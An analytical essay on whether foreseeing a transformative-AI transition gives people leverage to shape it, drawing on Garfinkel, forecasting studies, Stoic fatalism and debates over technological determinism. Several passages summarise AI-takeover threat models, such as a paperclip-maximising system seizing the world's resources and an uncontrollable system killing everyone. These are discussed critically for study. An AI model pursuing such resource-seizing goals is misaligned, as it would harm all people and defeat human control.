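# Does foreseeing a long-run transition mean we can shape it now?

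## From foreseeing a great change to acting on it

A transition is a large change in how the world works that is hard or impossible to reverse. The standard examples are the agricultural revolution, in which hunter-gatherers began to settle and farm, and the industrial revolution, in which machines and fossil fuels replaced muscle as the main source of power. Many people expect another, the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that can do all human work. A good number of them conclude that they should act now to steer it, because they can see it coming and it will matter enormously. But that conclusion also depends on whether they can change how the transition happens, and foreseeing it doesn't show that they can.

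### What counts as a transition

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, identified "practically irreversible change" as what the great technological changes of the past have in common. A change qualifies if no motivated group could muster the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because trying to get rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. They put farming and industry on a higher level because each replaced one kind of society with another, while electricity changed a great deal within industrial society.

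AI would belong on that higher level if it went far enough. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if machines come to replace human labour in most domains, the closest parallels in world history will be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Nobody can say with any confidence when this would happen. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts in a large survey gave 2047 as the median year for high-level machine intelligence, roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts)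 put an 80% probability on AI outdoing top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, with 2047 as the median year. Dates this scattered are a poor basis for a plan, but a person can reasonably expect an event without knowing its date, and this report's question is about that kind of foresight.

### The argument and the Englishman of 1780

The clearest statement of the inference from foresight to action comes from someone who rejects it. Ben Garfinkel, who now directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), spoke in 2018 to a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. There Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, gave what he called the intuitive argument:

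1. The future matters most. An effect that carries forward to later generations is likely to be more pressing, ethically, than one confined to the world today.
2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from the present.
3. Among the technologies likely to make especially large changes, AI stands out.

So working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future.

Garfinkel accepted most of this. He thought it very likely that the far future will look very different and that AI will be among the most transformative technologies. But he rejected the inference that we can therefore shape the transition now. That requires leverage, the ability of someone acting now to make a lasting change to a later outcome in a direction they can foresee, and none of the three premises is about that ability.

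Suppose one version of the future is better than another by an amount V, and somebody's work today raises the probability of the better version by p. The expected gain is p × V. Showing that AI is important shows that V could be large, but p could still be zero, or negative if the work backfires. If V is astronomically large, even a tiny p is enough, provided we know that p is above zero. V is also smaller than it looks if the two futures grow alike again after a century or so.

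Garfinkel considered an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialization to go well, in a way that has a lasting and foreseeable effect on today's world. He thought it unclear whether the man could have done much. He thought the same of people who lived during the early development of the wheel, steel, the steam engine or electricity. All of these transformed the world, but it is hard to think of anything one of those people could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Garfinkel concluded that a change's importance may be necessary for having leverage over it, but is certainly not sufficient.

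Asked what the Englishman might have tried, Garfinkel offered two ideas in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The Englishman could have decided which country ought to lead and helped the new technology spread accordingly, or he could have tried to speed up economic growth in the belief that growth has good long-run effects. Garfinkel found neither idea very convincing. Britain did gain an extraordinary lead by industrialising first, but that lead had largely faded two hundred years later. It is also not obvious that any individual, or even a large organisation, could have changed the institutions that gave Britain its lead.

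Some people in England saw trouble coming in 1780. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), cotton spinners complained about the new order to a parliamentary committee, which reported that year, and over a few decades power weaving displaced several hundred thousand skilled and well-paid artisan weavers. Parliament could perhaps have softened the blow, which would have been well worth doing, but this would not have shaped the twenty-first century unless the help had started something that continues today. The larger change was also much harder to see than the local damage. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) finds that steam had a big effect on productivity only after a substantial lag, and argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention. Someone watching output figures in the 1780s would therefore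 have missed the larger change.

The best candidate for a counterexample is the campaign against slavery, which took off in Britain during the industrial revolution. Its members wanted a particular moral change, they got it, and it has lasted. They may have had leverage, but Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that the economic upheaval moved power towards the kind of people who supported abolition. If so, the campaigners may have been pushing for a change that industrialisation was already making easier. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, discussed at length with the historian Christopher Brown whether abolition was bound to come as industry advanced. Even if the campaigners made all the difference, joining them would have given an Englishman leverage over slavery, but not over industrialisation.

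The case of the Englishman is somewhat weak evidence, because our failure to think of a good plan for him doesn't prove there wasn't one. But it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims they can influence a transition. They need to explain what could go one way or the other, and why the difference would last.

### Where leverage over AI might lie

Garfinkel went on to look for such an account, and considered three.

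One is instability. States are likely to compete over AI, and the competition might lead to a war between great powers. A leading state may fear that a rival is about to overtake it. New weapons may favour attack, or let a crisis escalate before anyone can intervene. In the 2020 interview he gave the example of underwater drones that track nuclear submarines. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can strike back after an attack, and a state that fears losing its submarines is less sure that it can. He found such worries plausible and wanted far more research on them. But there was so little research that no one could say whether AI would be destabilising, and other things, such as hypersonic missiles or the choice of a country's leaders, might matter as much. He also doubted, while admitting this was callous, whether a war of middling size by historical standards would make much difference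 to the world many generations later, even though it would be a catastrophe for those who lived through it.

Another possibility is lock-in, where an early decision about how to design or govern AI settles things for a very long time, as the drafting of the US Constitution seems to have done. Garfinkel replied that few decisions have lasted for centuries, and that people could rarely have known in advance which choice would turn out well.

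The remaining account concerns accidents. Engineers already find it difficult to build AI systems that behave as intended in all circumstances, and failures could become more serious as the systems gain power and responsibility. Most of the published case that an accident could derail civilisation came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and from essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the usual scenario, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. Garfinkel doubted that any one system would leap ahead like that. He also noted that developers ordinarily specify a goal or some form of feedback first, and the system then grows more capable under it. Machine learning can already handle things that nobody can spell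 out, such as how to recognise a face, so human preferences may not be so hard to convey. A reader who commented on the transcript of Garfinkel's talk answered that safety work matters just as much in either order, since catastrophe is possible in both cases. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the doubt about sudden leaps. By 2020 Garfinkel put the likelihood of a civilisation-ending safety failure at roughly a tenth of what he had believed when he first read Bostrom.

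Even so, he did not advise people to work on something else. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, so having even plausible routes to one put AI ahead of most. It was also badly neglected. By his count, probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with the very long run in mind. This is a modest, comparative judgement, since a person can think AI is the best available bet for influencing the far future and also think the bet will probably come to nothing.

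### What has changed since 2018

Parts of the talk are now out of date. The neglect has eased. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 17 researchers and 74 participants in three-month fellowships at that organisation alone. AI is also no longer confined to the laboratory. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Forecasters also expect general AI sooner. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast for the first general AI system on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

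Garfinkel's claim about timing now looks the most doubtful. In 2018 he thought irreversible decisions about AI were probably not likely any time soon, even if progress was rapid. Asked after the talk whether AI wasn't different from a steam engine, he granted that people might eventually hand so much over to machines that they could not take it back. But if that took, say, a thousand years, he was not optimistic that work done today could give people much control over how it went. Few forecasters would now use a thousand years, even as an illustration. In an interview summarised by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, says that AI far beyond human ability could arrive within two to three years, and wants developers to slow down now. Others expect less abrupt progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts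 in a pilot study gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the gains of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Superforecasters gave 8%.

The case for acting now is somewhat stronger when the transition is near. Garfinkel said in 2020 that an ancient Greek who had noticed electric eels was in no position to influence the electrification of the nineteenth century. People who expect a transition within a decade or two have a better idea of what the technology will look like and which institutions will handle it, so they can better choose what to do. But this doesn't establish that the outcome could go either way, since people can be close to an event and still have no influence on it.

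That requires a reason to think AI differs from farming and steam. Another reader of the 2018 transcript argued that wheels had to be round to work, whereas developers could build powerful AI in many different ways, so choices made now might affect which kind the world ends up with. Garfinkel gave a fuller answer in a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, after the host asked what a centre for the governance of the industrial revolution could have achieved. He conceded that there may be nothing anyone can do about a number of the risks from AI. He was more hopeful about controlling the systems themselves, because almost everybody wants AI to do what its users intend. If researchers find reliable methods in time, developers will adopt them without much need for treaties or compulsion. If they don't, someone may release a system that no one can control, and in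 the extreme case everyone dies, which would be permanent. The speed of safety research could therefore decide between two fairly stable futures.

This is a much better argument for leverage than the intuitive one, because it includes both an outcome that could go either way and a reason the result would last. But it works only if the technical problem is moderately difficult, since developers will solve an easy problem without extra help, and extra help is wasted on a hopeless one. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, below the average for his field. By the start of 2026, he was writing in GovAI's report that the transformation had begun and that the key question was what decision-makers could do to shape it.

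### Three reasons for doubt

The outcome of a transition may already be fixed. Garfinkel suspects it was for farming and industry, because competition favoured the societies that adopted them, whatever anyone foresaw or wanted.

Even where the outcome is open, people may be unable to steer the effects of their actions or make them last. Someone might change the future a great deal without being able to tell whether the change was for the better. Or they might push in the right direction, but the effect might fade, as Britain's lead did.

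Acting may also provoke what people fear. In the same interview, Garfinkel retells a story from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each has reason to think the other might and knows the other is thinking the same, so both become more likely to fire. A warning about a powerful technology can have a similar effect if those who hear it conclude that they should get the technology before their rivals do.

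## Foreseeing an outcome and foreseeing what an action will do

People who say they can see a transition coming may mean one of four things. They may foresee that it will come, when it will come, its path (who does what and in which order), or its character (what the world will be like afterwards, and whether that will be good). A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. Someone in 1780 might have guessed that machines would take over most heavy work without having any idea of the decade, of railways, or of how factory workers would live. Even someone who foresaw all four might not know what effect their own actions would have, which is what Garfinkel's Englishman needed to know.

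### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on a distinction of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, though they don't claim to know how. They imagine dropping an ice cube into a glass of hot water, in a passage that Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* picks out as one of the book's best. Everyone knows that the ice will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later. They call predictions like the ice melting easy calls. In another passage, reproduced in *Book Review*, they write that dates, names and the order of events are hard calls, while it is relatively easy to see that the laws of physics allow something.

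So far this is sensible and fits the list above. It is often easy to predict that a transition will happen, but usually hard to predict when or by what path. The disputed step is to treat its character as easy to predict too. Soares told the journalist Reed Albergotti that almost all the ways AI could go are bad for us, because flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. Albergotti (2025) objected in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that this can't be disproved. An interview on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* included a similar argument, that as chess computers improve, their next move gets harder to predict but the winner gets easier to predict.

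The analogies are weaker than they look. We trust the prediction about the ice because people have watched many ice cubes melt and physicists can explain why they do. Chess players have lost to computers many thousands of times, but nobody has observed a superintelligent AI. Developers are also trying to find a good future, not picking one at random. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they can't choose which future they get. That may be right, but then the prediction depends on how much control developers will have by the time it matters, which looks hard to judge. Yudkowsky himself once set a stricter standard in an early blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, where he wrote that few propositions about the future should seem forced, because prediction is hard and nobody should expect to know much about most of what is coming.

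When an outcome is easy to foresee because the details don't matter, nobody can change it by adjusting the details. Ice melts in a glass of water wherever you drop it and however you stir, so anyone who wants to keep the ice has to keep it out of the water. If the outcome of building AI is as predictable as melting, the same reasoning applies, and Yudkowsky and Soares do want nobody to build it.

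The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view of character. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they say that the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from complicated interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 described what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were wrong even in their overall direction, as he has conceded. They add that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

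They are nevertheless optimistic that people can influence how AI affects society. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its social effects. Firms, regulators and users can intervene at many points along that chain. They advise building institutions that can react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. This approach needs little foresight, but the influence it offers mostly comes later, since reacting to effects as they appear doesn't steer the transition in advance.

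The philosopher Seth Lazar defends "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems before it arrives, but he also sets out the objections to it. Some moral objections are that people who speculate about enormously powerful AI may be advertising it for the companies that sell it, and that they draw attention away from current harms. If they think only about the worst outcomes, they also have nothing to offer in the likelier case where society changes irreversibly without a catastrophe. Another objection is that forecasters tend to infer a technology's social effects from its internal properties and forget that people will repurpose it. For example, when language models appeared, some commentators predicted that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions on its own.

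Lazar responds by giving up all-things-considered predictions. He wants ethicists to start from plausible extensions of today's AI systems and institutions, and ask which particular hazards the systems would create in the institutions. He thinks this work is most worth doing where progress is fast, deployment follows quickly, the possible outcomes differ greatly, and people have ways to influence them. The last condition doesn't follow from the other three, and he supports it with a separate argument that designers can build values and safeguards directly into an AI system, which they could not do with cloning, for example. But his method works only for technology near enough to understand, and he leaves open whether truly transformative AI is that near.

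### How well people forecast decades ahead

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often hard to score, because many are too vague and the figures needed to check others no longer exist. Some are precise enough to score, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and many parents of children born in the 1990s were already alive in 1980.

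The psychologist Philip Tetlock, with Karvetski and colleagues (2024), ran a better test in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions secede. Each group included specialists in nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also included nine specialists in borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022.

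Each prediction received a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25 years, while the generalists scored 0.03 and 0.08. Someone who knew in advance how common such events would be, and gave every country that probability, would have scored 0.10 at 25 years. The specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not.

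Specialists did no better than non-specialists on borders. Both groups scored 0.15 at 25 years, only slightly better than the 0.17 someone could get by knowing just the overall frequency. The subject made more difference than the distance in time. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how reliably forecasters rated events that happened above events that did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On this measure, nuclear specialists reached 0.97 looking 25 years ahead, while forecasters reached 0.86 on borders looking only five years ahead.

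This is real but thin evidence that some people can foresee some things decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, the groups were tiny, and people spent about a minute on each country. About 65% of answers were zero. Luck also mattered. The nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but a single war would have reversed the result.

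The main limitation of these forecasts for judging leverage is that they only cover whether something would happen by a certain date. Nobody asked how harsher sanctions from other countries would affect Pakistan's weapons programme. The specialists may have known something about this. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few simple questions, including whether alliances could reassure a country and whether pressure could make it give up, would reproduce most of the specialists' answers. But nobody scored that knowledge. A diplomat can learn from an accurate 72% which country to worry about, but has to find out elsewhere what would help.

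### Dates for AI

Forecasts of AI differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI about as versatile as a person. In April and May 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050, and its superforecasters gave 2047.

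Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, as The Decoder explains. The panel had to imagine a much more capable system, one that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But Legg also expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought including new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, so by 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. A real disagreement of more than a decade therefore remains.

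The panel's dates are also later than they appear, since they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts put a 75% chance on its arriving by 2065. Without the assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived would be somewhere around 2057. (This is a rough sum, because it combines the medians of different people's answers.)

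Recent experience suggests that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters underestimated progress most. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. This is slightly at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are the more predictable part, although it is very easy to predict that an economy will not have changed much yet.

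Forecasters also change their minds together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the people it covers moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Dates that move this much with a few months' news are a poor guide to what will have happened by 2040. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are much closer to agreement that AI will have a large effect. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it will matter as much as agriculture or more. These are estimates of how much AI will matter, and a person could accept all of them without knowing whether a given law or research programme would make the result better.

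### Forecasts with and without the action

Most of the forecasts above are unconditional, meaning that they give the probability of an outcome averaged over everything people may do about it. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the outcome if someone takes a particular action. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they estimate how much the world will warm for a given path of emissions. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that much of history could be forecast only conditionally, because it depends on future discoveries, and to predict a discovery we would have to know it already.

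Two people can agree on the unconditional forecast and still disagree about what to do. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 considering whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks this is 90% likely if the regime survives, and gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving. The other thinks it is 20% likely if the regime survives, and gives the regime a 90% chance of surviving. Multiplying these probabilities gives 18% for both. But a policy that kept the regime in power would raise the first forecaster's estimate to 90% and the second's only to 20%, so the first should be alarmed by the policy while the second should hardly care.

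AI researchers have begun to collect conditional forecasts. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow in several hypothetical cases. They wanted to learn how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research. Anyone choosing a policy needs similar forecasts of what would follow if the policy were adopted.

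An unconditional forecast does put a limit on the conditional ones. The transition can fail to happen in two ways, with the act or without it:

P(no transition) = P(no transition, given the act) × P(act) + P(no transition, given no act) × P(no act)

The last product can't be negative, so the first product can be no larger than the whole. Dividing by P(act) gives

P(no transition, given the act) ≤ P(no transition) / P(act)

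Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that the transition will come and thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will fund a large safety programme. Then the chance of no transition, given the programme, is at most 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. The forecaster therefore can't consistently believe that the programme would probably stop the transition.

But take a worldwide ban that the forecaster thinks only 0.5% likely. The limit is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The forecaster can consistently believe that the ban would certainly prevent the transition, and that the transition is 99% likely partly because the ban is so unlikely. This is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares can hold that governments could stop AI if they acted, while many of their readers, including Albergotti, doubt that there is really a choice. Someone who calls a transition inevitable may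 mean that nothing would stop it, or only that nobody will try.

The bound also applies only to whether the transition comes. Someone who is sure that AI is coming may be quite unsure whether it will be a good version or a bad one. In that case, a similar calculation for the bad version puts almost no limit on what an action could do.

These probabilities are also conditional on learning that someone has acted, which is different from the effect of the action. Suppose governments would sign a treaty against advanced AI only if the technology were so close that no treaty could stop it, and that this happens in one case out of ten. In the other nine, a treaty would work, but governments aren't frightened enough to sign one. The transition then comes in every case. Given that a treaty is signed, the chance of stopping the transition is zero, and so is the bound. Yet a treaty signed regardless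 of how close the technology was would stop the transition nine times in ten. The opposite error is also possible. If governments banned AI only after it had already stalled, a ban would seem more effective than it is. The bound limits an action's causal effect only if whatever leads people to act has no connection to the outcome except through the action.

### The idle argument

People have long confused "it will happen" with "it will happen whatever I do." Ancient philosophers called this confusion the idle argument, and Cicero recorded it in *On Fate* in 44 BC. In his example, you are ill and wondering whether to call a doctor. According to the argument, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

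Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but denied that it makes action pointless. He said that some events are fated on their own and others only together with something else. If Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic games, it would be silly to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because the opponent is part of what is fated. In the same way, you may be fated to recover because you are fated to call the doctor.

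The same reply applies to probabilities. A doctor may be 99% sure that a patient will live because she is 99% sure that he will take his medicine, so her forecast gives him no reason to skip it. Likewise, if AI that can do all human work is nearly certain to arrive, that is because many people are nearly certain to keep building it. The forecast includes their work and whatever other people will do to make AI safe.

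But Chrysippus showed only that effort may matter, and some patients recover without a doctor. Even when effort is necessary, it may not have to come from any particular person. Milo can't wrestle without an opponent, but if one man declines, another will step up. Perhaps AI likewise needs thousands of engineers but no particular one of them. So although the idle argument is no reason to do nothing, refuting it doesn't give anyone reason to think that they in particular have leverage.

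(Some forecasts change what people do, and so change the outcome as well. That is a separate complication.)

### The factors of leverage

It helps to write down everything that has to go right. Section 1 gave the expected gain from an action as p × V, the change in probability times the difference in value. Foresight enters at several places in that product, and it is easier to see where if we split it up:

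expected gain = t × V × d × (2q − 1) × s

Here t is the chance that the transition comes, and V is now the difference in value between its better and worse versions, assuming the whole difference lasts. If the transition comes, the action raises or lowers the probability of the better version by d. The chance that it raises that probability is q, and s is the share of the effect that lasts.

The term 2q − 1 appears because a mistake does harm. With probability q the action raises the chance of the better version by d, and with probability 1 − q it lowers that chance by d. The average change is qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d. This is a simple calculation, not a published result. It shows which part of the calculation a given piece of knowledge affects, but it can't be used to settle disputes about AI.

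Let V be a million units of whatever we care about. Suppose an action shifts the chance of the better version by a tenth of a percentage point, so d is 0.001, and a tenth of the effect lasts, so s is 0.1. The table gives the expected gain for different values of the other two factors.

| Chance of the transition (t) | Chance of the right direction (q) | Expected gain (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 |
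| 1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −20 |

Going from 50% confidence in the transition to certainty doubles the expected gain, and so does raising q from 0.6 to 0.7. At q = 0.5 the expected gain is zero, however certain the transition is and however large V is. If q is below 0.5, being surer of the transition lowers the expected gain.

The sum assumes that the action would do as much harm if it went wrong as it would do good if it went right. Often this is false. A safety technique that fails may cost some money and do little other damage, in which case it can be worth trying at even odds. But if a failed attempt to control AI gave people false confidence, it might do more harm than a successful one would do good, and then even q = 0.6 might not be enough.

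The formula also leaves out attempts to prevent or delay the transition, because people who make them are trying to change t itself. A high t should discourage them if it is high because the transition would happen despite any attempt to stop it, but much less if it is high only because nobody is expected to try.

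## Outcomes that are predictable because competition drives towards them

Competition is the most common reason for thinking that a transition would happen despite any attempt to stop it. If societies that turn down a technology lose ground to those that adopt it, a forecaster can expect the technology to spread without knowing what any particular society will decide. This is a case of convergence, where different starting points and choices lead to the same outcome. The forecast is reliable because individual choices make so little difference to the result.

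### How competition can settle an outcome

Scholars have argued for decades about technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Constructivists, who oppose this view, study how particular people settled on a particular design, and they usually find that the design could have been different. The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks both sides can be right because they look at different scales. He proposed a mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, to explain why determinism should hold at larger scales.

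Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Some of these arrangements make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that have them tend to outgrow their rivals, conquer them or be copied by them, sometimes out of fear. After enough of this competition, nearly all the societies that remain have the effective technology and whatever institutions it requires, even if nobody planned or liked that result.

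Japan's rulers, for example, kept tight control of firearms for some two centuries, while the country was at peace, had little contact with outsiders and faced no serious rivals. That restraint ended after American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and was building factories.

A simple illustration, which isn't Dafoe's, shows why scale matters. Suppose societies that adopt a technology grow faster than those that refuse it by a rate g. After T years, the ratio of the adopters' output to the refusers' has grown by a factor of e^(gT). If the adopters start with a tenth of the world's output and g is one percentage point a year, they have only about 15% after 50 years, but 94% after 500. A larger advantage speeds this up, so if g is ten percentage points, they reach 94% in 50 years. Someone who studies one country over a decade will therefore mostly see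 people making choices, while someone who studies the world over centuries will mostly see convergence.

Competition makes an outcome predictable only if there are rivals, the technology gives an advantage to whoever adopts it, and the advantage is large enough to matter in the time available. The pressure to adopt should be much weaker where one power is secure, or where rivals have agreed to hold back and can check on each other.

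### The case that the future of AI is already written

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the strongest current argument for applying this reasoning to AI. It argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay its arrival at the bottom. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and the paper ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the paper point by point. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company builds AI meant to help individual people keep their place in the economy.

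Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues add the recent example of OpenAI, which trained the language model GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

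This is good evidence that few inventions depend on a single inventor. If Bell had given up in 1875, telephones would still have arrived at about the same time. It is weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult belonged to the same industrial civilisation and had learned much the same chemistry. We also hear only about inventions that somebody made, and nobody has a list of those that were possible for centuries before anyone thought of them. Drago gives one likely example, a Greek device from the second century BC for calculating astronomical movements, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD. He accepts that each technology makes others possible, but says that people can still choose which of those to work on. People can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows, and hacking tools don't have to come before defences against them.

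Their next premise concerns civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met people whose ancestors had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. The Aztecs nevertheless had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to how octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes.

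Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built an almost straight road more than sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts. He doubts the usual explanation, that Mesoamericans had no suitable animals to pull carts, because people can push them and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He concludes that either civilisations have some choice about what to develop, or they don't always find the best technology.

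Either possibility is enough to refute the claim that people will develop roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever they choose. But the wheel is consistent with Dafoe's mechanism, because Mesoamericans went without carts only while they had no competitors who used them. *No True Scotland* collects surprising cases of divergence from before the modern era and argues that they should persuade us that more technological paths are viable than we would naively assume. That seems right about the ancient world, but the cases are a weaker guide to the present, when every large country can see roughly what the others are building.

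The premise about bans matters most for policy. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to promote a chip with a back door for officials, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues don't count the restrictions on nuclear power as a success for human control, because countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. They think the real test is a technology without substitutes, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them.

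Drago answers that people can create a substitute where none exists. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported renewable energy while it lost money, until it was cheap enough to compete. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. Drago's reply is good, although the process took decades and countries kept burning coal in the meantime. The nuclear example also gives Barnett and colleagues less support than they need. Nobody prevented nuclear weapons from existing, but eighty years later only nine countries have them, although many others could have built them.

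His most serious objection is that nobody could show the thesis to be false. Barnett and colleagues start by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but by the end they claim only that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Supporters of the thesis can then say that a technology wasn't decisive, whether people develop it early or never develop it. This is a fair complaint, but supporters can answer it by judging a technology's advantage before they know whether anyone will develop it. The thesis would be in serious doubt if a technology promised a large and quick advantage to whoever adopted it, had no good substitute and was within reach of several rivals, and none of them developed it for decades.

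Barnett and colleagues think AI will offer this kind of advantage. A machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refuses AI will fall far behind. They also think that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which assists them. For example, someone cleaning a room with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago hopes that assistive AI can stay competitive, because many more customers will want to keep their own jobs than to eliminate other people's, and a large market would help developers improve it quickly. He also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, which he described as stumbling. Agents have improved enormously since then, so this part of his case is much weaker.

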